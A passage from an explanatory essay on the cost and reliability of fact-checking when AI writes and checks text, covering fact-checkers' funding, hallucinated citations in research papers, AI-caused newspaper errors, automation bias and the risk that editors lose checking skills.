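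Other articles were distorted versions of a genuine report, and in many of these over 70% of the claims were still accurate. A checker might have to confirm several true sentences before reaching a false one.

Articles like these can also waste a newsroom's time. An article that looks harmful and cites well-known institutions gets checked first, but the checkers may then find that they can't resolve it without an expert. A desk that chooses its 96 daily checks by how alarming articles look could use many of them on articles it can't resolve alone.

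### What a human check costs

Fact-checking organisations publish a lot about their finances but very little about the cost of a single check. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), based on a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, gives their budgets and staff numbers but no hours or pay per check. The rough estimate below takes its descriptions from the scale that GPT-5.2 used for the work of verifying an article. The times above the first level are assumptions, as is the $40 an hour for wages and overheads, which would be far too high in many of those 71 countries.

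| What the article needs | Assumed time | Cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, since it is easy to debunk | under 1 minute | under $0.67 |
| A look at a few public sources | 15 minutes | $10 |
| Hours of research or specialist reading | 3 hours | $120 |
| An expert's help or restricted data | 8 hours | $320 |
| Experts for several claims, some of which may stay unresolved | 24 hours | $960 |

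GPT-5.2 placed the average article at about the third level. If that is right, a human check would cost roughly $120, nearly 700 times as much as the agent's. But nobody timed a human check, and the two human annotators against whom the researchers calibrated GPT-5.2 also scored the articles without looking anything up. The scale also measures the work of checking every claim, while an editor deciding whether to print an article could stop at the first serious error.

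Budgets give another estimate of the cost. The most common budget in the survey was $100,000 to $500,000 a year. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports over 750 fact-checks and related pieces for the year, or about three per working day. An organisation in that budget range would spend $130 to $670 on each piece if it published as many as Full Fact, and $400 to $2,000 if it published one per working day.

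These figures are too high for the check alone, because the budget also pays for other work, such as the media literacy programmes that about two thirds of the organisations run. A published check also involves more people than the one who looks up the evidence. Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams for *Human and technological infrastructures* and describe six groups that take part, including editors, outside fact-checkers and social media managers.

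In the survey, 62% of fact-checking organisations had ten or fewer full-time employees. Even PolitiFact, one of the best-known American fact-checkers, has only about 20 to 25 journalists and editors, according to the Greek media site iMEdD Lab.

A newsroom checking its own text before publication can spend much less, since it doesn't have to write an article about each check. Bergens Tidende needs one to four minutes for a short version of its own reporting, which would cost $0.67 to $2.67 at $40 an hour.

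### When the price matters

Whether a publisher can afford a check depends on what the article earns. If advertising brings in $5 per 1,000 views, an article needs 36 views to pay for an 18-cent agent check, 2,000 views to pay for a 15-minute human check and 24,000 views to pay for three hours of research. Many local news stories would earn enough for the agent check, but few would cover three hours of research.

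If a person supervises the agent, most of the money goes to the person. Five minutes reading the agent's evidence costs $3.33 of a total of about $3.51 per article, so making the agent free would save only 5%. Reading the evidence on all 2,000 articles would take 167 hours, or about 28 checkers working six hours a day. That is a third of the 84 needed to check everything by hand, but still seven times the staff in the example.

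Whether machine checking is affordable therefore depends much less on the high cost of checking relative to writing than on how many items need a person's attention. If the agent could reliably clear nine articles in ten without supervision, three people could read the evidence on the rest. If its errors are hard to predict, the publisher has to pay all 28 people or accept some errors.

Fact-checking organisations have started to use AI, partly to save money. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53% had made AI tools part of their work, but 49% named high costs as a difficulty. The price of a basic check can't be the main obstacle for most of them, because 10,000 checks at 18 cents each would cost $1,800, a serious expense only for the 14% of organisations with budgets of $20,000 or less. Staff time and more expensive tools may account for the rest of the cost. The share that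 expect AI to take the lead in their work within three years fell from 13% to 6%.

### Fewer organisations with less money

The Duke Reporters' Lab has counted fact-checking projects since 2014. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports 437 active projects on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but more than double the roughly 180 at the end of 2016. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years when its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

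The number of fact-checking projects has fallen about 6% from its peak, but this probably understates the loss of verification capacity, because a project that halves its staff still counts as one project. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 38% of organisations cut full-time staff in 2025 and 23% added some. The share of organisations covering each topic on the survey's list also fell, from 75% to 56% for climate science. The survey took place in February 2026, so it probably missed organisations that had already closed.

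Three-quarters of the organisations described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Their money had come mainly from grants and from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and both sources became less secure in early 2025. The end of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, reduced media funding in many countries. The US National Science Foundation also ended dozens of grants to researchers who study misinformation, according to Full Fact (2025). The loss of those grants hurts research more than daily fact-checking.

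Meta had paid outside organisations to check posts on its platforms since December 2016. On January 7, 2025, it announced that it would end the programme in the United States, where it had ten partners. Poynter (2025) reports that similar arrangements in about 119 countries stayed in place. The effect on the ten US partners varied. PolitiFact, for example, avoided large layoffs by moving its Meta staff to a new section on health claims.

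Many fact-checkers outside the United States still depend on Meta for funding. Meta supplied 34% of the average organisation's revenue in 2025, down from 46% a year earlier. Of the 85 organisations that reported how much they received from Meta's fact-checking programme, 32 got more than half of their revenue from it, including 18 that got more than three quarters.

Traditional fact-checkers may soon lose their work with Meta. In September 2026, the company began testing its version of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that Meta suggested its work with traditional fact-checkers could end. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, asked it to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks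 Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

Volunteers' notes cost Meta far less per item than professional checks, but the two may cover different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. This suggests that notes would leave most of that website's work undone, though volunteers may also have written notes on many false posts that the website never looked at.

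The payer also influences which claims get checked. Meta's rules prohibit its partners from checking political speech (Stremlau, Mota and Gonzalez, 2026, *The future of fact-checking in the algorithmic society*). In 2025, as Meta's share of fact-checkers' revenue fell, the share of organisations that focused mostly on political content rose from 11% to 19%. The fall in Meta's share could explain this rise, but so could elections or a change in who answered the survey.

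### Which falsehoods were worth checking

With less money, fact-checkers have to be more selective. Full Fact's *What's the harm?*, published on October 5, 2026, reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the organisation checks, and examines how much of it causes harm. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examined 112 examples that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and together drew tens of millions of views. Most were videos, audio or images, but some were false statements by chatbots.

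The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items gave people a substantially false idea of something, rather than being wrong only in a narrow sense. They judged that only 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as a financial loss, damage to somebody's health or violent unrest. The other 66 had little or no potential to do so.

If Full Fact had been able to identify the 66 beforehand, it could have checked about two and a half times as many potentially harmful items with the same effort. That should sometimes be possible, because before finding out whether a claim is true, a checker can ask what would happen if people believed it. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, recommends choosing claims this way, which would put a fake cure for cancer ahead of a fake video of a celebrity's dog.

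The 41% applies only to the items in Full Fact's collection, which Full Fact describes as a snapshot. Its staff had probably already passed over many trivial items, so the harmful share of all AI-made falsehoods in circulation could well be lower. The researchers also judged each item's potential harm rather than its actual effects, and Full Fact had not always established that AI was involved.

A claim can look harmless until somebody acts on it. An AI-written article that exaggerates a drop in visitors to a local library would probably be a low priority for a national fact-checker, but it could influence a council vote.

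### Why the market may pay too little

A reader can't tell whether anyone checked an article. Suppose a subscriber would pay an extra $6 a month for a newspaper that checks everything, and checking costs the newspaper $4 per subscriber each month. If subscribers could tell which newspapers check, checking would be profitable. But if half of the newspapers that promise to check don't, and subscribers can't tell which, the promise is worth only about $3 to them. The honest newspapers then lose $1 per subscriber. Some stop checking, which makes the promise worth even less, a process economists call adverse selection.

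Readers learn only about the errors that somebody finds, which limits how much reputation can slow this down. A newspaper that keeps printing falsehoods may eventually lose its readers, but a newspaper that publishes its corrections can look less reliable than one that never looks for mistakes.

Fact-checkers show their work so that readers can judge its quality. The International Fact-Checking Network's code requires members to document their checks in enough detail for others to repeat them. This also makes the results very easy to copy, since a rival can report in one sentence what took somebody else three hours to establish.

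Suppose a check costs $300 and is worth $50 to each of 20 newspapers. It is worth $1,000 to them together, but no single newspaper would pay $300 for it, especially if it could wait for another to pay. Each could contribute $15 and come out ahead, but somebody would have to organise that and deal with those who refuse to pay. Economists use the term "public good" for something that many can use at once and that is hard to withhold from people who don't pay.

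Charging readers would solve part of the funding problem but defeat much of the purpose, because people could read false claims for free but would have to pay for the corrections. In the survey, 96% of organisations put none of their fact-checks behind a paywall. Most also let AI companies' programs collect their articles, and only 3% had a formal agreement with an AI company, down from 5% a year earlier. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) quotes the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, as saying that AI-generated summaries are undercutting fact-checkers' business models. A chatbot that repeats a fact-check may inform more people than the original did, but the organisation that did the work loses the visitors it needs for advertising or donations.

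At the same conference, the media executive Peter Erdelyi argued that fact-checkers should stop relying on public and charitable money and look for customers. They could monitor misinformation for insurers, write guides for pharmacists or train staff at clinics. Of the 20 organisations he has studied, only two or three are funded by donations alone. Customers like these can pay because they lose money or time directly to false claims, and because the service is made for them and a rival can't simply copy it. But they will mostly pay for checks in their own fields. An insurer has no reason to check whether closing the Elm Street library would save $400,000, so that check depends on whether the local newspaper has the staff to make a phone call.

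## How many errors get past human checkers, and why

A newspaper that can afford to check facts by phone still depends on the caller to notice errors. We can't say how many errors checkers miss without knowing how many there were, and for most news articles nobody knows. Academic references are an exception, because large databases list most existing works and can be used to check whether a cited work exists. Invented references are therefore the best-measured fault in machine-written text.

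### References to works that do not exist

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before journal review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A program searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and tidied up the remaining titles. The program searched the indexes again, then tried Google Scholar.

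Some genuine references fail any such search, because of a typing error or because no index lists the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't call any single unmatched reference a fake. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, and they count only the rise above that level. If 1% of references had failed to match in 2022 and 1.39% in August 2025, they would attribute the extra 0.39% to hallucination. These are their estimates for August 2025:

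| Collection | Share of references attributed to hallucination | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references, which assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. But language models are the most likely cause, since the arXiv subfields with the most signs of AI writing also tend to have the most unmatched references. The method also misses some fakes, because Google Scholar may list an invented title that several papers cite, and the program then counts it as real.

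Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a program to check 97.1 million references for fabrications in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in the medical journal The Lancet. The references came from PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and for the first seven weeks of 2026 the figure was one in 277. About 91% of the program's flags were correct, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

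Both research teams find that fabricated references rose steeply from the middle of 2024, but their totals differ widely. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in just over three years, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Part of the gap probably comes from references that Topaz and colleagues did not count. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* points out that the team left out the roughly 23% of references without a working identifier, and suspects that these include the most blatant fakes. I trust the trend much more than either total.

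Zhao and colleagues also measured how many fake references got past arXiv's moderators and journal review. The moderators screen new manuscripts with the help of automated tools. The manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of hallucinated references found in those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references still got through. For journal review, the researchers looked at 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references.

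The 85.3% shows that editors and reviewers seldom removed fake references from the papers they accepted. It isn't the share of all fake references that survive peer review, because it leaves out preprints that journals rejected. The tenth of journals with the highest impact had markedly fewer hallucinated references and the lowest tenth had markedly more, but there was no clear pattern among the rest.

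### Checks that nobody made

Most of these errors got through because nobody checked for them. Zhao and colleagues note that arXiv's moderators don't systematically audit reference lists, and journals rarely ask reviewers to do so. Reviewers focus on whether the methods are sound and the conclusions follow. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they don't thoroughly check references, though the exact share is uncertain with so few respondents. Authors don't reliably catch these errors either, since 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

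Errors get past reviewers partly because checking takes so much work. A reviewer would have to look up 30 to 50 references per paper, usually without pay. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from AI and computer security conferences through a program, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen people then took about a month to check these by hand and found 739 invalid.

Reviewers also missed invalid references before chatbots. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of the conference papers had at least one invalid reference, and in 2025 the share was 1.61%. This weakness in peer review probably does more damage now that language models have made convincing references easier to invent.

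"Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told the Indian news site ThePrint. He says 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly to make authors check more carefully. Topaz prefers that journals correct a paper if it has only one or two fake references and they don't affect its findings. About 91% of the papers his team flagged had only one or two.

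Journals could probably remove most invented references by running automated citation checkers on every submission. The checkers would still miss real references that don't support the sentence citing them, like the ones Wikipedia volunteers found in the beetle article. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or incomplete citations are the bigger problem. Finding them requires reading the cited paper, and Zhao and colleagues say that reliable automated methods are still under development.

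### How errors got into newspapers

No database of all true statements about council meetings exists to check news stories against, so the evidence on newspapers is mostly individual cases. Tobitt (2026) collects these cases in *AI in journalism*, for the British trade publication Press Gazette. Her list contains only errors that somebody noticed and made public, so it can't be used to estimate how common errors are. But the editors involved often explain which check failed.

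In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had made it with AI for King Features, which supplies ready-made sections to newspapers. Searching for the titles would have taken a few minutes, but the Sun-Times said its editorial team hadn't reviewed the section before it was printed.

In the spring of 2026, the New York Times quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre attacking "turncoats" in a speech, but he had not used the word. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The paper's correction, published more than two weeks later, said that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The invented quotations at Fjell-Ljom were the same kind of error, and in both cases a comparison with the original would have exposed it. But an editor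 who assumes that a reporter's quotations are genuine has no reason to repeat that comparison.

The technology site CNET is a rare case where people worked on every text and we know how often they missed errors. Around the end of 2022, it published 77 short articles on personal finance drafted by an AI tool. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After someone pointed out factual errors in one article, the same editorial team audited all 77, and CNET issued corrections to 41 of them. Only a small number needed substantial correction, and other faults included incomplete company names and transposed numbers. The tool is long out of date, but editors may still behave the same way. The team found these errors in the audit, so they presumably knew enough to catch them the first time. People who polish a draft may feel they have also checked it for mistakes, which is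 a different task.

Invented quotations can also get past an attentive editor. In September 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, commissioned an article on private health care from a freelancer who used the name Victoria Goldiee. She had an impressive list of publications, and her pitch already quoted a Toronto doctor. When he contacted the doctor, she said she had never heard of Goldiee. He then wrote to people Goldiee had quoted in other publications, and several said they had never spoken to her.

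One of those articles appeared in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland. Its editor, Joshua King, told Hune-Brown that the quotations hadn't made him suspicious because they were "what I would have expected those quoted to have said". He had effectively checked them against his own expectations, which a language model's invented quotations are especially likely to match. A professor quoted in the article hadn't said the words attributed to her, but she agreed that they were "the sort of thing I might say".

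An email to the professor would have settled the matter before publication, but asking the person quoted doesn't always work. An architect quoted in another Goldiee article, for the design magazine Dwell, didn't remember an interview and couldn't find any messages from Goldiee, but she wasn't certain. She was happy with the quotation because it sounded exactly like her, so she would have said yes to a checker who asked only whether she stood by it.

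Goldiee's earlier bylines had reassured Hune-Brown, and other editors have made the same mistake. The Canadian magazine Policy Options accepted an article by "Daniel Robson", who appears not to exist, partly because other Canadian outlets had published him. Its editor, Les Perreaux, told Press Gazette that publication had become a credential. Each editor took earlier publication as evidence that someone had checked the writer, so when one outlet's check failed, the next outlet was less likely to check.

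### Why people who do look miss errors

Even specialists with plenty of time miss many errors. Specialists in the DeepFact experiment, working alone, misjudged 39% of the hidden claims, most of which contained a planted error. Checking a claim in a research report is harder than checking the day of a council meeting, so the figure doesn't apply to newspapers. But it is one of the few figures from experiments where somebody knew beforehand where the errors were.

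One reason is that people judge whether a sentence is true partly by how easy it is to read. That is normally reasonable, because people who write clearly and precisely about a subject have often studied it. But language models write just as smoothly when they are wrong. In an experiment reported in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people rated fluent hallucinations 6.28 on average and true texts 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few participants the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) finds that evaluators recognise fewer of a chatbot's errors as its answers become more fluent and plausible.

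In the library paragraph, "The branch has lost a third of its visitors since 2019" reads just as well whether the true figure is 30% or 13%. A misspelt name or a clumsy sentence might prompt an editor to look something up, but the editor loses that prompt when a model removes such flaws.

Errors are also rare enough that people stop expecting them. According to truth-default theory, people believe what they read or hear unless something makes them suspicious, which usually serves them well because most information is accurate enough. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies this theory to AI text, including students' hallucinated references.

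Some faults are rare, such as fake references in published papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate for PubMed Central of about one fake in 370 references, or roughly one in every seven papers, since the papers in their sample average about 51 references. By Topaz and colleagues' count, a reviewer who checked every reference in ten papers a year would find a paper with a fake about once in 28 years. Submitted papers probably contain more fakes than published ones, but a reviewer could still do this tedious work for a long time without finding any.

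Checkers may also become less accurate during long sessions. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to judge whether short news texts came from a machine and whether they were legitimate or fake. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". If the same happened to fact-checkers, they would start to flag correct statements as well as miss errors.

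I wouldn't build a work schedule on this result. Half of the participants judged 12 texts or fewer, so the evidence for a decline comes from a minority who chose to continue. The published totals are also inconsistent. The paper describes 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, but it reports only 2,318.

### When a machine has checked first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person accepts something wrong from the machine. For example, a checking agent wrongly reports that Dana Ruiz isn't on the council, and the editor cuts a genuine quotation. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, the agent passes an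 incorrect vote count of 7–3, and the editor doesn't check the minutes.

The effort needed to correct an error seems to matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material using suggestions, some of them wrong, that appeared to come from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A newsroom tool that lets an editor approve a text with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it would similarly discourage the editor from rejecting flawed texts.

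DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested what happens when an AI fact-checker is often wrong or unsure. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw fact-checks by people, and others either saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts or could choose to see them. ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true ones, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

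The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Someone who believed 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones would score 60% − 30% = 30 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points on average. The AI's verdicts did not improve it. Discernment fell by 4.5 points among people who had to see the AI's verdicts, but this could be chance.

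The averages don't show the harm in particular cases. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by about 13 points. When its answer about a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by about 9 points, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as a sign that the story might contain some truth.

This early result comes from a model that answered without searching the web, and a current agent would get many more of the true headlines right. Readers' responses to a wrong verdict may have changed less. The experiment also has a limit that better models don't remove. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so DeVerna and colleagues could not measure how people respond to that error, which is the most dangerous one for an editor who relies on a checking agent.

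People also reject correct advice from machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the public with people at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Participants identified something, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The specialists in the DeepFact experiment also rarely switched from a correct answer to the agent's wrong one.

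Neither experiment suggests that people simply approve whatever a machine tells them. But in both, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which probably made them less likely to accept its mistakes. *Trusting the Tool*, a paper mainly about AI systems that look for software flaws, summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first. An editor who sees the machine's verdict first has no answer of her own to defend. The West Point experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, so it doesn't show how often people miss something the machine failed to flag.

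Asking the machine to explain its output is a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a link to the page of the minutes that records the vote would make a verdict on the Elm Street library easy to check, while a well-written paragraph about why the tally is plausible would mostly make the verdict more persuasive.

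Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, tested whether people trust machines more than human fact-checkers. They showed 291 American adults social media posts with headlines labelled as checked by either an AI system or people. On average, participants trusted both equally, because they saw AI as more objective and precise but also as lacking human judgement, and these beliefs cancelled out. Participants also found a verdict easier to understand when it cited contradicting evidence than when it pointed to suspicious wording.

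If editors also trust machine and human verdicts equally, telling them that a verdict came from a machine won't make them much more careful. But Liao and colleagues measured trust, not whether participants noticed wrong verdicts. Equal trust would be a mistake if either the machine or the person were more accurate.

### Why recognising AI text is a different skill

Much of the research on machine-written text tests only whether people can tell that a machine wrote it. Most can't. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written self-descriptions. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In an older study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Peer reviewers did no better with abstracts of papers in their field, according to a survey described in *LLM or Human?* (2026). Loth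 and colleagues also found no significant difference between ratings of human and machine text, although people wrote only about 2% of the texts.

People who often write with language models do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine people to judge magazine and newspaper articles, half of them by AI. Russell and Karpinska also worked on the newspaper audit. The results for the first 60 articles were:

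| Annotators | AI articles they recognised | Human articles they wrongly called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Four who never or rarely used AI for writing | 57% | about 52% |
| Five who often used it for writing | 93% | about 4% |

The first group's accuracy was close to chance, but it rated its confidence at 4 out of 5. The five frequent users judged 300 articles in total, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. Paraphrasing the AI articles, or having the model disguise its style, did not fool the majority. The frequent users looked for words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for predictable sentence patterns and vaguely optimistic endings.

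The five annotators' vote was more reliable than their individual judgements. One of them recognised only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, a model new to all five, and none once its style was disguised. The researchers had found one very good annotator and then recruited four people with a similar background, so the result shows that some people can recognise machine-written text very well, but not that every frequent user can. All the models in the test are now old, and newer ones may have fewer obvious patterns.

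Neither the poor results nor the good ones measure how many errors people catch. An overused word can help a reader guess who wrote a sentence, but it doesn't show whether the sentence is true. Loth and colleagues checked their AI texts for factual consistency beforehand so that participants' ability to spot hallucinations would not affect the results. The five frequent users never had to find a false claim, and nobody knows whether they would be better at it than the other four.

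*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) tested whether participants could identify the author and judge legitimacy on the same AI texts. For legitimate texts, they identified the author correctly 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and judged legitimacy correctly 65.8% of the time. For fake texts, the figures were 58.6% and 75.1%. Judging legitimacy is still far from an editor's job, because readers can often reject a fabricated story as implausible, while an editor also has to catch errors that don't make an article implausible, such as a wrong date.

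Knowing that AI wrote a text doesn't seem to help people judge its truth either. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi paid participants for correctly classifying news items as true or false. In one phase he told them the probability that AI had produced each item, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Knowing that AI wrote an article is more useful for deciding what to check first, as in the earlier example of the four checkers.

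## Whether people lose the skill of checking

Most of today's editors learned to check facts before AI tools could help them. If a tool takes over the work, they may get worse at it, and new editors may never learn it. This is deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken it over. It would do particular harm among checkers, whose job includes catching the tool's mistakes. The argument that it will happen has three steps:

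1. People need practice to acquire a skill and to keep it.
2. A tool that does the task takes the practice away.
3. People need the same skill to supervise the tool.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Operators who used to run a plant by hand now watch a computer run it, and take over if something goes wrong. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level in a few moves, while beginners overshoot and keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, experienced operators may perform like beginners. They also have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual.

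Knowledge fades in the same way, because people easily recall only what they use often, and they forget classroom lessons they don't practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. The most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely intervene.

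Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that cockpit automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Fact-checking consists almost entirely of diagnosis and judgement, so automation may weaken it more than it would a manual skill.

Editors have more time than pilots. An editor doesn't have to decide within seconds whether the Elm Street library has lost a third of its visitors, and even one who is out of practice can work through the annual returns slowly. But the extra time only helps if the editor first notices that the figure looks odd.

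Whether a tool reduces people's practice at checking depends on what it does. A model that only writes gives editors more text to check, so they may get more practice. At Bergens Tidende, the reporter still compares each short version with her own story. An agent that finds the evidence and proposes a verdict takes over the checking. An editor who reads its explanation gets practice in judging explanations, but little in finding evidence. Deskilling is therefore mainly a problem when machines do the checking and people supervise.

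### Where the next checkers would come from

Catalini and colleagues apply the argument to people who have not yet learned the skill. In what they call the "Missing Junior Loop", firms automate routine work because it is cheaper, and juniors lose the work that would have taught them to judge a machine's output. In simplified form, their equation is:

yearly change in skill = learning rate × study^γ × (practice + f × simulated practice)^(1 − γ) − skill that fades

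The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a skill depends on theory rather than practice. The factor f, also between 0 and 1, measures how closely a simulation resembles real work. The model multiplies study by practice, so someone with no practice, real or simulated, learns nothing however much they study.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a trainee's practice falls from 20 hours a week to 5. With a quarter of the practice, the trainee learns at √¼, or half, the former rate. A fixed share of skill fades each year, so the trainee's skill eventually settles at half the level it would have reached. If the trainee adds 10 hours a week of simulated checks that are half as good as real ones, learning recovers to about 71% of its former rate. Catalini and colleagues recommend such simulations and expect AI to make good ones cheap. They don't estimate γ or f for any occupation, so the equation shows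 how the loss would occur but not its size.

The evidence that firms are cutting junior jobs is mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite a fall in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but this fall may have other causes. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises research in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakens once economists account for remote work. A study of job advertisements in 110 economies found that advertisements for exposed occupations declined relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts.

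Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years, and their hiring of junior staff even more. They were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new junior when the work required judgement and knowledge of the context. If newsroom managers think the same way, a trainee's job is safer if it involves phoning council members than if it involves rewriting press releases. But these are expectations, and only 80 of the firms were in media services.

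Interviews with software engineers show how the training can disappear without anyone deciding to end it. In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), senior engineers describe using AI for small tasks they would once have given to a beginner. One had let many juniors go and saw no measurable effect on productivity. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, because the harm would appear only years later, when the firm needs new seniors. At a large company with a formal training programme, juniors kept getting work whether or not this was the quickest way to get it done.

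*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that training fewer juniors would eventually leave fewer people able to evaluate a text. Each check would then cost more, even in fields where checking works well today.

### A month of practice with an AI fact-checker

Researchers have rarely studied whether any of this happens to checkers. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none about deskilling.

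The closest test comes from researchers who study how people use computers. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 British and American adults for four weeks. Each took part in three sessions, two weeks apart, and each session had three stages:

- Participants judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake.
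- They discussed the same items with a chatbot that could search the web and tried to steer them to the right answer. They then judged the items again.
- They judged new items without the chatbot.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell from one session to the next, and by week four it was 15.3 points lower than at the start. The whole decline was in recognising fakes. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, whereas it would have risen if participants had simply begun to answer "real" more often.

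The fall may not reflect a loss of skill. Participants also judged items at the start of each session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. If they had lost skill, their scores on those items should have fallen too. Those scores were 6.8 points lower in week four than in week zero. The difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error also includes a fall of 15 points. The larger drop came right after participants had used the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still relying on help that was no longer available.

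The experiment had no comparison group that judged the same items over the same four weeks without AI, so it can't show whether the chatbot made people worse at the task. People may get worse at a repetitive online task by the third time they do it anyway. The test also used only 49 items, and each person judged four new ones at the end of a session, so a few harder fakes in the last week could have lowered the score.

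The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Before the experiment, Rani and colleagues removed the six items it misjudged, so participants practised with it only on items it judged correctly. Noticing a tool's errors is the skill a supervisor needs most, and the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have become worse at it.

Participants judged their own progress poorly. About a quarter began as sceptics and came to believe the AI was teaching them to spot false information, even though the group's accuracy after using it was falling. A newsroom that asks its staff whether they can still check well might get an equally unreliable answer.

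### Doctors who used a detection tool

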